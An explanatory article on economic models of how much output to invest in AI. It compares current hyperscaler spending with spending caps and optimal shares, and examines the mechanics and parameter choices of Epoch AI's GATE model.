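# Economic models of the optimal share of GDP to invest in AI

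## The question, present spending and the economics it rests on

Growth models are equations that describe how an economy's output depends on its workers, technology and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other durable equipment. Economists have long used them to work out how much of its income a country should save and invest. Some now use them to ask how much of this year's output should go into artificial intelligence (AI) if AI will transform the economy later.

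A dollar spent on chips cannot be spent on food, housing or schools. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how large the later gain is, when it comes, whether spending now brings it sooner, and how much weight the people who pay give to the people who will benefit.

The AI investment share is a year's spending on AI hardware, data centers and AI research, divided by total output in that year. Output can mean one country's gross domestic product (GDP) or gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, which is roughly $110 trillion. The choice matters because a sum equal to 3.5 percent of US GDP is only about 1 percent of GWP.

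Much of the interest in this question comes from GATE, a model from the research organization Epoch AI in which it is optimal to invest a fifth or more of world output in AI almost immediately. By comparison, all private fixed investment in the United States, including housing, was about 18 percent of US GDP in 2025.

### Optimal shares, assumed ceilings and actual spending

GATE's figure of a fifth of GDP is an optimum. The modelers specify what AI spending achieves and what people value, and a computer searches for the spending path that leaves people best off. Anyone who rejects the result has to reject an assumption or the method.

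A ceiling is a limit that a modeler sets by hand because spending has to stop growing somewhere. The best-known ceilings come from forecasts of AI progress, which depend on how much computing power developers will be able to buy. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI model with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would then double roughly every two years until it reached a cap. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which suggested that a government might spend 0.75 percent of GDP for about four years. Because she expected such a model to be worth more than either project, she raised this to 1 percent for five years, or 5 percent of one year's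 GDP in total. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as the final training run, which left 1 percent of the largest economy's annual GDP for the run itself.

Cotra's 1 percent is thus a guess, based on two precedents, about what somebody would be willing to pay for one training run. It is not an estimate of what would be best for anyone, nor is it a yearly investment share. The five years at 1 percent are closer to a yearly share, and large technology firms have already passed that rate, although they spread the money over rival projects and many uses.

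Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy included more economics. He simulated software research, hardware research and rising spending on training runs together, and measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The modeler still sets the path of spending. Both works are now mainly of historical interest, but people still quote ceilings of this kind as recommendations and optimal shares as forecasts.

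Actual spending, finally, is a matter of accounts, and the accounts are messier than one might expect.

### What firms spend now

Most available figures are for capital expenditure, which is what firms spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and compares the total with the size of the US economy.

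| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' capital expenditure, worldwide ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| US GDP ($ trillion) | 25.5 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| Capital expenditure as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Capital expenditure as a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

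The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP, and the five firms are on course to spend well over that share this year. The figures in the 2027 column are less reliable than the rest because none of the firms had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from signed contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets.

Later reports support the forecast for 2026. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, the four largest spenders (the same firms without Oracle) spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At the end of October, they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from a little over $640 billion in January. The October guidance equals about 2.3 percent of US GDP, and including Oracle would bring the share to roughly 2.5 percent.

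These ratios are approximate, mainly because the companies report worldwide spending, while GDP covers only production in the United States. A data center that Microsoft builds in Ireland adds to the numerator, although the denominator excludes Ireland's output. The firms also define capital expenditure differently, since Microsoft and Meta include some leases that Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle leave out.

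The figures also include spending that isn't for AI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all five firms were already spending heavily on ordinary cloud computing in 2022. Some AI spending, meanwhile, is missing from the figures. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, point out that the big firms increasingly lease data centers from others, so their own capital expenditure could increasingly understate the buildout. Wachter and Wachter put the capital expenditure of five smaller data center owners, including xAI and CoreWeave, at $38 billion in 2025, on top of the $381 billion. The figures also omit AI researchers' salaries because firms book them as running costs, although they belong in the AI investment share as defined above.

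Spending equal to 2.4 percent of GDP does not mean that AI makes up 2.4 percent of GDP, because national accountants subtract imports, and much of the equipment in an American data center comes from abroad. The GDP figure is also flawed. In a study listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch researchers calculate that official statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

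A stricter measure counts only AI-related investment within the US. National accounts don't report this separately, so Epoch AI estimates it by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, counting everything above that trend as AI, and adding data center construction and networking equipment. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses this method and puts AI investment at about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent before the boom.

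Most of the difference between 0.8 percent and 2.4 percent can be reconciled with simple arithmetic. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures imply that the four firms spent about $130 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of 1.7 percent of US GDP. About 70 percent of such spending takes place in the United States, which leaves 1.2 percent. Subtracting the US part of what the same firms spent each year before the boom, about 0.3 percent, leaves between 0.8 and 0.9 percent. The rest of the difference is due to timing, because spending has risen so fast during 2026 that the first quarter is a poor guide to the year.

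Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a conference paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates AI investment from gigawatts of data center capacity instead of company accounts. He puts the cost of one gigawatt at about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power supply. He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion. Work before 2033 on another 118 gigawatts, due for completion later, brings the total to $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the size of the economy at the time, that would exceed the canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms. The figure covers the whole physical buildout, including leased sites that the technology firms' own accounts omit, and assumes that developers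 finish the planned projects on schedule. His earlier estimate, published by Columbia Business School, was roughly 2.8 percent.

To compare current spending with GATE, we have to measure it as a share of world output. The analyst firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The 2026 figure is a little under 0.9 percent of world output, which is $110 trillion. It includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out research salaries, but no plausible correction would raise it to a fifth of world output.

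### The planner's problem

Economists derive an optimal share by imagining a social planner, a decision-maker who divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximize people's welfare over time. This separates what would be best for everyone from what is profitable for a particular firm, which can sell only some of the benefits of its investment and has to consider its competitors.

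In its standard form the problem reads:

maximize Σₜ e^(−βt) · (cₜ^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

subject to Cₜ + Iₜ ≤ Yₜ in every year t.

The first line adds up wellbeing over all years, where c is consumption per person. It does not include investment, so the planner values a data center only for the consumption it makes possible later. The second line is the budget, under which consumption C and investment I together cannot exceed output Y. Production links the two lines, because next year's output depends on this year's investment.

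The discount rate, β, is how much less the planner values wellbeing for each year it is delayed. (Many textbooks instead use β for the discount factor, the number by which wellbeing is multiplied for each year of delay.) At 1 percent a year, wellbeing fifty years from now counts for 61 percent as much as wellbeing today. At 5 percent, it counts for 8 percent as much. A planner with the 5 percent rate will give up very little now for a transformation that arrives in the second half of the century.

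The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. At consumption c, an extra dollar is worth c^(−η), so doubling consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a half when η is 1 and to a quarter when η is 2. This matters for AI investment because people will be much richer after a successful transformation than they are now. A planner with a high η is therefore reluctant to take from the relatively poor people of 2026 to give to the very rich people of 2060.

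In the standard formula, η also measures aversion to risk. A dollar matters less in a rich year than in a poor one, and for the same reason it matters less after a lucky outcome than after an unlucky one. With a more elaborate formula, economists can set risk aversion separately from the willingness to shift consumption over time. Wachter and Wachter use a risk aversion of 3 and a willingness to shift consumption that corresponds to an η of 1.

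The solution rests on a comparison at the margin. Suppose the planner takes one dollar per person from consumption today and invests it until year t, by which time it has grown to Rₜ dollars. The cost today is c₀^(−η). The benefit, seen from today, is e^(−βt) · Rₜ · cₜ^(−η). If the benefit is larger, the planner should invest more, and if it is smaller, less. At the best plan the two are equal for every year. Economists call this condition the Euler equation, and with a constant yearly return r it boils down to a short rule:

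growth rate of consumption = (r − β) / η

If the return is 5 percent, a planner with a discount rate of 1 percent and an η of 2 wants consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, about the rate rich countries have been used to. If AI raises the return to 30 percent, the same planner wants consumption to grow by 14.5 percent a year.

A higher return on investment may raise or lower the saving rate, as Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the field. Each dollar saved buys more later, which is a reason to invest more. But a higher return also makes people richer later, so an extra dollar is worth less to them then, and this favors consuming more now.

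The rule so far covers total investment. To find AI's share, the planner must also divide that investment between AI and everything else, such as roads, factories and housing. By the same logic, each dollar should go where its return is highest. The return on each use falls as more is spent on it, so the planner shifts money until no reallocation would help. A large AI share is therefore optimal only if the return on AI spending starts high and stays high as the spending grows.

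### Why it matters that machines could replace labor

In ordinary growth models, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because labor is scarce. A workshop with one lathe for every worker gains little from a second lathe for each. In a common textbook formula where capital earns a third of income, doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 26 percent and cuts the return on the next machine by more than a third. If an economy tried to grow by adding machines, each new one would soon be hardly worth its cost.

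Trammell and Korinek start from the fact that firms can turn output into more capital, such as machines, but not into more labor. As capital accumulates, labor becomes the scarcer input and limits output. Growth has continued for two centuries because technology has kept making each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year in developed countries.

Economists use the substitution parameter, ρ, to measure how well an abundance of one task or input makes up for scarcity of another. When ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarce one limits output. For capital and labor as a whole, current evidence points to a value of zero or less.

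Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. In the extreme case output becomes

Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is labor, and A and B are their productivities. The two terms simply add up, and a shortage of workers no longer holds the machines back. Trammell and Korinek read A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.3, the millionth machine contributes 0.3 a year just as the first did, and the return on capital stays at 30 percent however much capital there is. If half of what the machines make goes into new machines (and none wear out), the stock grows by 15 percent a year with no new inventions at all. Wages make up an ever smaller part of income. If technology also raises A over time, growth itself speeds up. The planner's wish to consume early does not stop this. For any fixed η, as they show from the Euler equation, the saving rate cannot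 fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

Partial automation lies between today's economy and that extreme, and its gains are smaller. Economists often model production as a long list of tasks that must all be done, of which machines can do a fraction b and people must do the rest. If ρ is −1 and machines are so cheap that their number is no constraint, the limit on output is L/(1−b)². With half of the tasks automated, output can reach at most four times what people would produce alone. With 90 percent automated the limit is 100 times, and with 99 percent it is 10,000 times. The remaining tasks are a bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and so limits output however abundant the other inputs become. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, as the economy approaches full automation, the point at which AI can perform every task that people are now paid for. The optimal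 share is therefore very sensitive to whether a model allows the economy to reach full automation.

Once labor no longer limits growth, something else might, and the usual candidates are land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek grant that an indispensable resource in fixed supply would eventually halt growth, but they doubt that one will limit it soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. If the share stayed constant at 5 percent, growth would settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating indefinitely, but they calculate that automation would still raise that rate more than tenfold.

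The effects of automating research are harder to predict than those of automating production. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and one widely used estimate of how much harder implies that automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. It could still produce a burst of rapid progress while the computing capacity used for research grows quickly. There is room for that growth, since US spending on information processing equipment was under 2 percent of GDP in 2024. Such a burst might speed up the development of machines that can do all other work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the acceleration may then be permanent, whereas it would have faded if only research were automated.

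All of this concerns what happens once the machines exist. Their review also contains an argument against rushing to build them. If it is possible at any cost to build machines that do all human work, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if the machines never get cheaper. A planner who expects the transformation to arrive on its own has less reason to pay for it today, and expecting to be richer later is, if anything, a reason to consume more in the meantime. To justify investing a large share of GDP now, a model needs to show either that present spending brings automation forward or that chips and knowledge built today will still be productive when it arrives.

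## How GATE turns spending into automated work

Epoch AI built GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to show how present spending could bring automation forward. "Endogenous" means that the speed of AI progress depends on how much the simulated world spends on it, not on a schedule set in advance. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into three modules. An AI development module converts money into computing power. An automation module determines from that computing power what share of tasks AI can perform and how many "digital workers" there are to perform them. A macroeconomic module converts their work into output, part of which pays for more AI.

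### Hardware and research

A dollar of AI spending can go to hardware (chips, data centers and chip factories), to research on better hardware, or to research on better software. All three uses raise effective compute, which in symbols is

C = Q × S

where Q is the number of operations that the world's AI hardware can perform in a year and S is software efficiency. S starts at 1 in 2025. If new algorithms let developers reach the same result with half the operations, S doubles. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition or language modeling halves every 8 to 16 months. They use 16 months, because progress toward automating all work is probably slower than progress on a narrow benchmark.

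Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware provides. Its starting value of 10^18 comes from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost about $40,000.

Better software improves every chip already in place, while better hardware improves only the chips that people buy afterwards. Suppose that the world's chips do 100 units of work a year. If researchers double software efficiency, the same chips do 200 units. If they double hardware efficiency instead, the installed chips do exactly what they did before. The gain arrives as new chips replace old ones. If 30 percent of the stock wears out each year and buyers keep adding the same dollar value of chips, half of the gain takes a little over two years to arrive. In the model's terms,

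yearly change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + (new hardware in dollars) × H × S

The 30 percent wear rate comes from a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips failed after 2.8 years on average. Erdil and colleagues also justify the rate by obsolescence, but this argument is weaker because an outdated chip loses resale value while still performing as many operations as before.

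Research raises H and S according to two equations of the same form:

growth rate of H = θₕ · H^(−φₕ) · Iₕ^(λₕ) · Λₕ

growth rate of S = θₛ · S^(−φₛ) · Iₛ^(λₛ) · Λₛ

Here I is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant set so that the equation matches the initial growth rates of 27.5 percent a year for hardware and 70 percent for software.

The exponent λ measures how much extra spending speeds up research. At the default of 0.14, doubling the budget makes progress only 10 percent faster, and a hundredfold increase does not quite double its speed. Epoch AI's online documentation derives the default from a loose estimate of the returns to extra researchers (0.4) and an allowance for price effects (0.35). The first figure comes from work on the chess program Stockfish. The second is needed because some of the extra money raises the cost of research instead of adding researchers. Epoch AI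 also uses 0.14 for hardware, so the model's projections of chip progress rely partly on evidence from computer chess.

The exponent φ measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. To keep the growth rate steady, the research budget must rise in proportion to H^(φ/λ) for hardware and S^(φ/λ) for software. The documentation gives the ratio λ/φ as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. After a tenfold improvement, the budget needed to sustain the same growth rate is therefore 6.3 times larger for software and 1.6 times larger for hardware.

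The paper itself implies very different numbers. Erdil and colleagues calculate φ from a λ of 0.4, then put it into an equation where λ is 0.14. Taken literally, their values mean that the software budget must grow about 190 times for each tenfold improvement and the hardware budget 3.5 times. The software ratio falls to 0.44, whereas it is above 1 with the documentation's values. According to the documentation, progress speeds up when the ratio stays above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, even if investment keeps rising. Epoch AI also lists the returns to research among the parameters that matter most. The documentation is probably the better guide to what the simulations use, because it accompanies the interactive model.

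Several other defaults also differ within the paper, and in each case the documentation settles the matter:

| Default value | Paper, tables | Paper, text | Online documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible software efficiency | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^4 |
| λ for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| φ for software | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.11 (implied) |
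| φ for hardware | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.027 (implied) |
| Part of the distance over which automation rises | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The last factor in the research equations, Λ, represents the limits of technology. It is the fraction of the distance between initial efficiency and its ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling.

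For hardware, the ceiling is 10^23 operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. Epoch AI bases it on an estimate of the most operations present chip technology could ever perform per unit of energy, and assumes that electricity gets ten times cheaper and that a chip lasts ten years. The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic. The documentation also calculates a figure for the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, about sixteen times lower, but does not use it. The H100's starting speed is a 16-bit figure, so a comparison at the same precision would reduce the most that hardware can contribute from five orders of magnitude to less than four.

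GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, a number Epoch AI describes as highly speculative. Epoch AI chose these four orders of magnitude mainly because algorithms have improved by about that much since 2014 and it seems reasonable to expect the same again. One calculation in the documentation, based on image recognition, suggests that ten orders of magnitude of improvement are possible, and a comparison with how much computation a human brain performs in thirty years suggests twelve. Epoch AI allows any value from 100 to 10^12.

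### The price of building quickly

Chip factories take years to build and depend on specialized machines that few firms make. GATE therefore includes an adjustment cost, the extra cost of building capacity quickly rather than slowly. If x is the new hardware installed in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then

total cost ÷ ordinary price = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

By default, the timescale a is two years and the exponent χ is 4. If the hardware installed in a year equals the existing stock, x is 1 and the multiple is (3^4 − 1)/8, or 10. If it adds 30 percent to the stock, the multiple is (1.6^4 − 1)/2.4, or about 2.3.

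| New hardware in a year, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after 30% wear | Average cost, as a multiple of the ordinary price | Cost of the last chip, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | +170% | 39 | 125 |

Because 30 percent of the stock wears out every year, the planner must add 30 percent just to keep it level, and pays more than twice the ordinary price to do so. Doubling the stock in a year requires adding 130 percent, including the 30 percent that replaces wear, and costs 16 times the ordinary price.

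Some evidence supports the timescale. A study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. There is much less evidence for the exponent. Economists usually give ordinary capital an exponent of 2. Epoch AI chooses 4, from a range of 3 to 5, because it reasons that compute must be considerably harder to expand. Within the documented ranges for both parameters, adding 100 percent in a year costs between 2.3 and 156 times the ordinary price.

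The formula depends on the ratio of new hardware to old, so the size of the starting stock matters a great deal. The documentation puts the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10^28 operations a year. At 10^18 operations per dollar, that much compute would cost only $10 billion. The documentation also puts initial spending on compute at $200 billion a year, twenty times the value of the whole stock. With the default adjustment costs, that spending would buy only about $13 billion worth of chips at ordinary prices.

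Epoch AI cites estimates of the world's total AI compute that are ten to thirty times larger than GATE's starting stock. It reduces them because owners could not use all of that hardware for AI training. If the starting stock were 10^29, the same $200 billion would buy about $52 billion worth of chips, four times as many. A low starting stock therefore makes early spending look much less productive than it is.

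When the planner builds very fast, adjustment costs make the number of chips installed in a year grow only with the fourth root of spending, so doubling that number takes roughly sixteen times the money. These costs discourage fast building, but a planner who builds fast anyway will have an enormous investment share, with most of the money going to adjustment costs and only a little to chips.

GATE also limits total computing, because chips give off heat. The default limit, 2×10^38 operations a year, assumes that computing can release at most 1 percent as much heat as the Earth radiates. The limit has almost no effect until well beyond the amounts discussed here.

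### From computing power to digital workers

Each year the planner divides effective compute between training AI models, which makes them more capable, and running them (inference). The compute needed to train a model doesn't depend on how much it is used, since developers can copy it as often as they like, but the compute needed for inference grows with the amount of work.

GATE treats all training as one continuous run, adding each year's training compute to the total. Developers actually train many separate models, but the simplification probably introduces little error because training budgets have grown so fast that the most recent additions make up most of the total.

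Using more compute to run a model can replace some of the compute used to train it, because the model can reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. In GATE, running a model with 100 times as much compute improves it as much as training it with 10 times as much. GATE limits this substitution to a 100,000-fold increase in running compute, which has the same effect as 316 times as much training compute.

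The share of tasks that AI can perform then follows from training compute, including this allowance for longer running. Below about 10^30.6 operations the share stays at its starting value of 10 percent. Above that it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

share = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log₁₀ compute − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the share of tasks AI can perform by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 55 percent at 10^33.5 operations to 100 percent at 10^36.5. The last tenfold increase requires far more computation than the earlier ones and automates no more tasks, but it is still very valuable because the final tasks are the bottleneck.

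Being able to perform a task is no use without enough compute to run the model. Erdil and colleagues express this as the number of operations it takes to match one human worker for a year. If i is a task's position in the order of difficulty, from 0 to 1, then

operations per digital worker per year = 10^(15 + 9i)

The easiest task takes 10^15 operations. Epoch AI bases this on early software for reading printed characters, which needed about a million operations per character. The hardest task takes 10^24 operations, a billion times as many. For this figure, Epoch AI starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 3×10^22 a year, and multiplies the yearly total by 10 to 100 because brains are efficient.

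At these rates, one H100 chip can replace about 1,000 people at a moderately difficult task. At the hardest task, replacing one person takes about 30 chips, which cost roughly $1 million. The entire starting stock of compute could run only 10,000 digital workers at that task, compared with a human labor force of 3.6 billion. So even if someone trained a fully capable model tomorrow, people would still do the hardest tasks until chips and software improved by several orders of magnitude.

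An AI model needs even more compute for tasks it can do only by running longer. If a task needs ten times more training than the model has had, each digital worker takes a hundred times more compute. Training a larger model therefore reduces the compute needed to do difficult tasks. GATE also assumes that using a larger model on easy tasks takes no extra compute, although each step of a larger neural network normally takes more computation. This assumption holds only if larger models need fewer steps, or if developers can compress them into smaller ones without losing much capability.

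### The distance to full automation

The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5×10^25 operations. The simulation reaches full automation at 10^36.5 operations, about 63 billion times as many.

At their ceilings, better hardware would supply 5 orders of magnitude, better software 4 and running the hardware for longer 2.5. The total of 11.5 is slightly more than the whole gap, so in principle these improvements could close it without any increase in the amount of hardware used for training. But hardware and software improve more slowly as they approach their ceilings, so a planner who wants to close the gap quickly has to buy more hardware.

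A rough calculation starts from a run of 5×10^25 operations, which uses $50 million worth of hardware for a year at 2025 prices. It assumes that hardware efficiency initially doubles every 2.5 years and software efficiency every 16 months, and that research budgets grow just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress then slows only because of the ceilings on hardware and software efficiency.

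| | Limit | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware (orders of magnitude) | 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Better software | 4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Longer running | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Left for spending | none | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Training hardware needed, at ordinary prices | $50 million or less | $16 trillion | $240 billion |

Reaching full automation after ten years would require $16 trillion of training hardware, about a seventh of a year's world output. Reaching it after twenty years would require $240 billion, less than the five largest American technology firms spent on capital in 2025. Adjustment costs would raise both sums, the first far more than the second. Neither sum includes the hardware for running digital workers.

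Most of the money in a fast scenario therefore pays for bringing full automation forward by a decade. This helps explain why the simulated planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone, as Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports.

Automation also begins quite soon on this path. The share of automated tasks starts to rise at 10^30.6 operations. Running models for longer immediately supplies 2.5 orders of magnitude of that, so training only has to reach about 10^28 operations, roughly 200 times the starting run. The starting stock of compute can perform almost exactly that many in a year, so a planner who used all of it for training could come close to the threshold in that time without buying more chips.

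### Starting values and the state of AI in 2026

The starting run of 5×10^25 operations is Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, a year before the simulation begins. The documentation gives the trend in training compute as five orders of magnitude a decade. Three years of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 1.6×10^27 operations by the end of 2026, some thirty times the starting value. Full automation would then be 9.3 orders of magnitude away, even without counting better software.

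On those figures, AI would not yet have reached the point where the automated share rises above 10 percent. This part of the rule looks doubtful, because the first 200-fold increase in training compute automates no additional tasks in GATE, while Epoch AI itself cites research suggesting that current systems can automate tasks that older ones could not.

GATE starts with $200 billion of spending on compute, which is roughly what the major AI firms invested in 2024. Wachter and Wachter's forecast for 2026 is nearly four times that. The starting figure for software research, $5 billion, is 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. If the true figure were $50 billion, multiplying research by ten would cost ten times as much as it does in GATE. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as work still to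 be done before the model can produce realistic predictions.

### Where the automation threshold comes from

The estimate that full automation needs 10^36.5 operations comes from the 2020 draft report in which Cotra also proposed her 1 percent spending cap. No one had trained a system that could do all human work, so Cotra based her estimate on biology. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network of comparable power. As alternatives, she considered the computation in one human upbringing and in the whole of evolution.

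The comparisons give very different answers. The brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first thirty years of life, and Gemini Ultra's training used fifty times as many. At the other end, Epoch AI's range for the threshold extends to 10^41. The default is a central value from Cotra's distribution, and stating it to half an order of magnitude is misleadingly precise.

Epoch AI allows any threshold from 10^33 to 10^41. In the ten-year scenario above, a threshold of 10^33 would cut the cost of training hardware from $16 trillion to about $5 billion, which a single firm could pay. At 10^41, the hardware would cost more than 4,000 times world output, making full automation within ten years impossible. The threshold affects the cost of reaching full automation more than any other input does, and the evidence for its value is among the weakest.

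The default may also be too high because it may not account for software progress since 2020. Cotra's estimate assumed the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's 2023 model states its threshold in "2022 FLOP", meaning operations that use the algorithms of 2022, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. GATE measures software efficiency from 2025. If software improved at GATE's rate in between, an operation in 2025 achieved about ten times as much as one in 2020, and Cotra's figure should fall to roughly 10^35.5. The documentation mentions no such conversion. Making it would cut the cost of the hardware for the ten-year scenario from $16 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

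A more basic objection to the threshold is that the rule makes capability depend on computation alone. In its defense, Erdil and colleagues cite scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of data it learns from. They also cite the history of AI, in which general methods that used more computation repeatedly beat cleverly designed ones. This is good evidence that more computation makes models better, but it doesn't show how much a model needs to do a given job, let alone every job.

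### Data and other missing inputs

Scaling laws describe data as well as computation, but GATE has no separate stock of data. The documentation counts better data as part of software research, so the planner can pay to improve data but never runs out of it. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their timelines too optimistic, particularly for tasks that involve physical experiments or real-world action, where data is expensive to collect. They also cite projections that developers will exhaust the public supply of training text.

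According to the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the best way to use more training compute is to enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. In the ten-year scenario, physical training compute grows by 6.6 orders of magnitude, so the data would have to grow about 2,000-fold. Developers can generate some of it with AI and let models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This works better for mathematics and programming than for jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

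Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing, data, hardware and energy can continue until 2030. It describes chip or energy shortages, tighter regulation and a change in investor sentiment as more credible causes of a slowdown. This gives some reassurance that the trends can continue for the next few years, but GATE simulations normally cover eighty years.

Treating all computation as interchangeable causes a related problem. Some steps of training must happen one after another, and chips need time to exchange data. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that such delays could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. The ten-year scenario requires a run of about 10^32 operations. Unless engineers find a way around these delays, extra chips would contribute less and less over the last and most valuable part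 of the path.

The count of digital workers has the same weakness, because running a model also takes memory and fast connections between chips. A chip that doubles operations per dollar without improving memory or connections will not double the number of digital workers. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of hardware for running AI that compares these features as well as raw speed.

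Some software improvements make existing AI abilities cheaper to use, while others make new abilities possible. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, mostly does the former. In GATE, both kinds of improvement raise the same variable, S, so a technique that only cuts the cost of existing services also brings full automation closer in the model. Such techniques may account for a good part of the measured gains in software. If so, GATE overstates how quickly software research extends the range of tasks that AI can do.

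Finally, GATE's planner pays only for computation, although Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that AI would probably need robots and other equipment to replace people at every task.

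## How GATE arrives at a fifth or more of world output

GATE's third module calculates how much the world can produce with people and digital workers combined, then divides that output between consumption and investment. The optimal AI share comes from that division.

### From digital workers to output

World output in a year is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined labor of people and digital workers. K is ordinary capital, such as buildings, roads and machines other than AI hardware. F is something in fixed supply, such as land, and A is general productivity. The exponents set how strongly each input affects output. At the default α of 0.35, 10 percent more ordinary capital raises output by about 3.4 percent. The default μ is zero, so land and natural resources don't affect output unless a user changes that setting.

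Combined labor is

T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where Tᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i. If AI can perform the task, people and digital workers both count. If it can't, only people do. The default for the substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, which Erdil and colleagues take from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the United States, a different matter from how easily one task replaces another. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the tasks that remain.

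These formulas set a limit on what partial automation can achieve, however many digital workers there are:

| Share of tasks automated | Combined labor, at most | Output, at most, with the same ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 7.3 times |
| 90% | 350 times | 45 times |

The multiples compare an economy with unlimited digital workers to one with none. If ordinary capital grows as fast as output, output eventually rises by the same factor as combined labor.

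The simulated economy quickly approaches these limits for the easier tasks. Once an AI model has had enough training, GATE's starting stock of compute could put about 400 billion digital workers on each of the easiest 30 percent of tasks. In a June 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, which is more growth than they had expected so early.

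### Growth by accumulation

Before automation, the planner can add to ordinary capital but not to the number of workers. After full automation, the planner can also add digital workers by building more chips. Doubling the chips doubles the digital workers, and if ordinary capital doubles too, output doubles. GATE then behaves like the Y = AK economy described earlier, which grows by accumulation alone.

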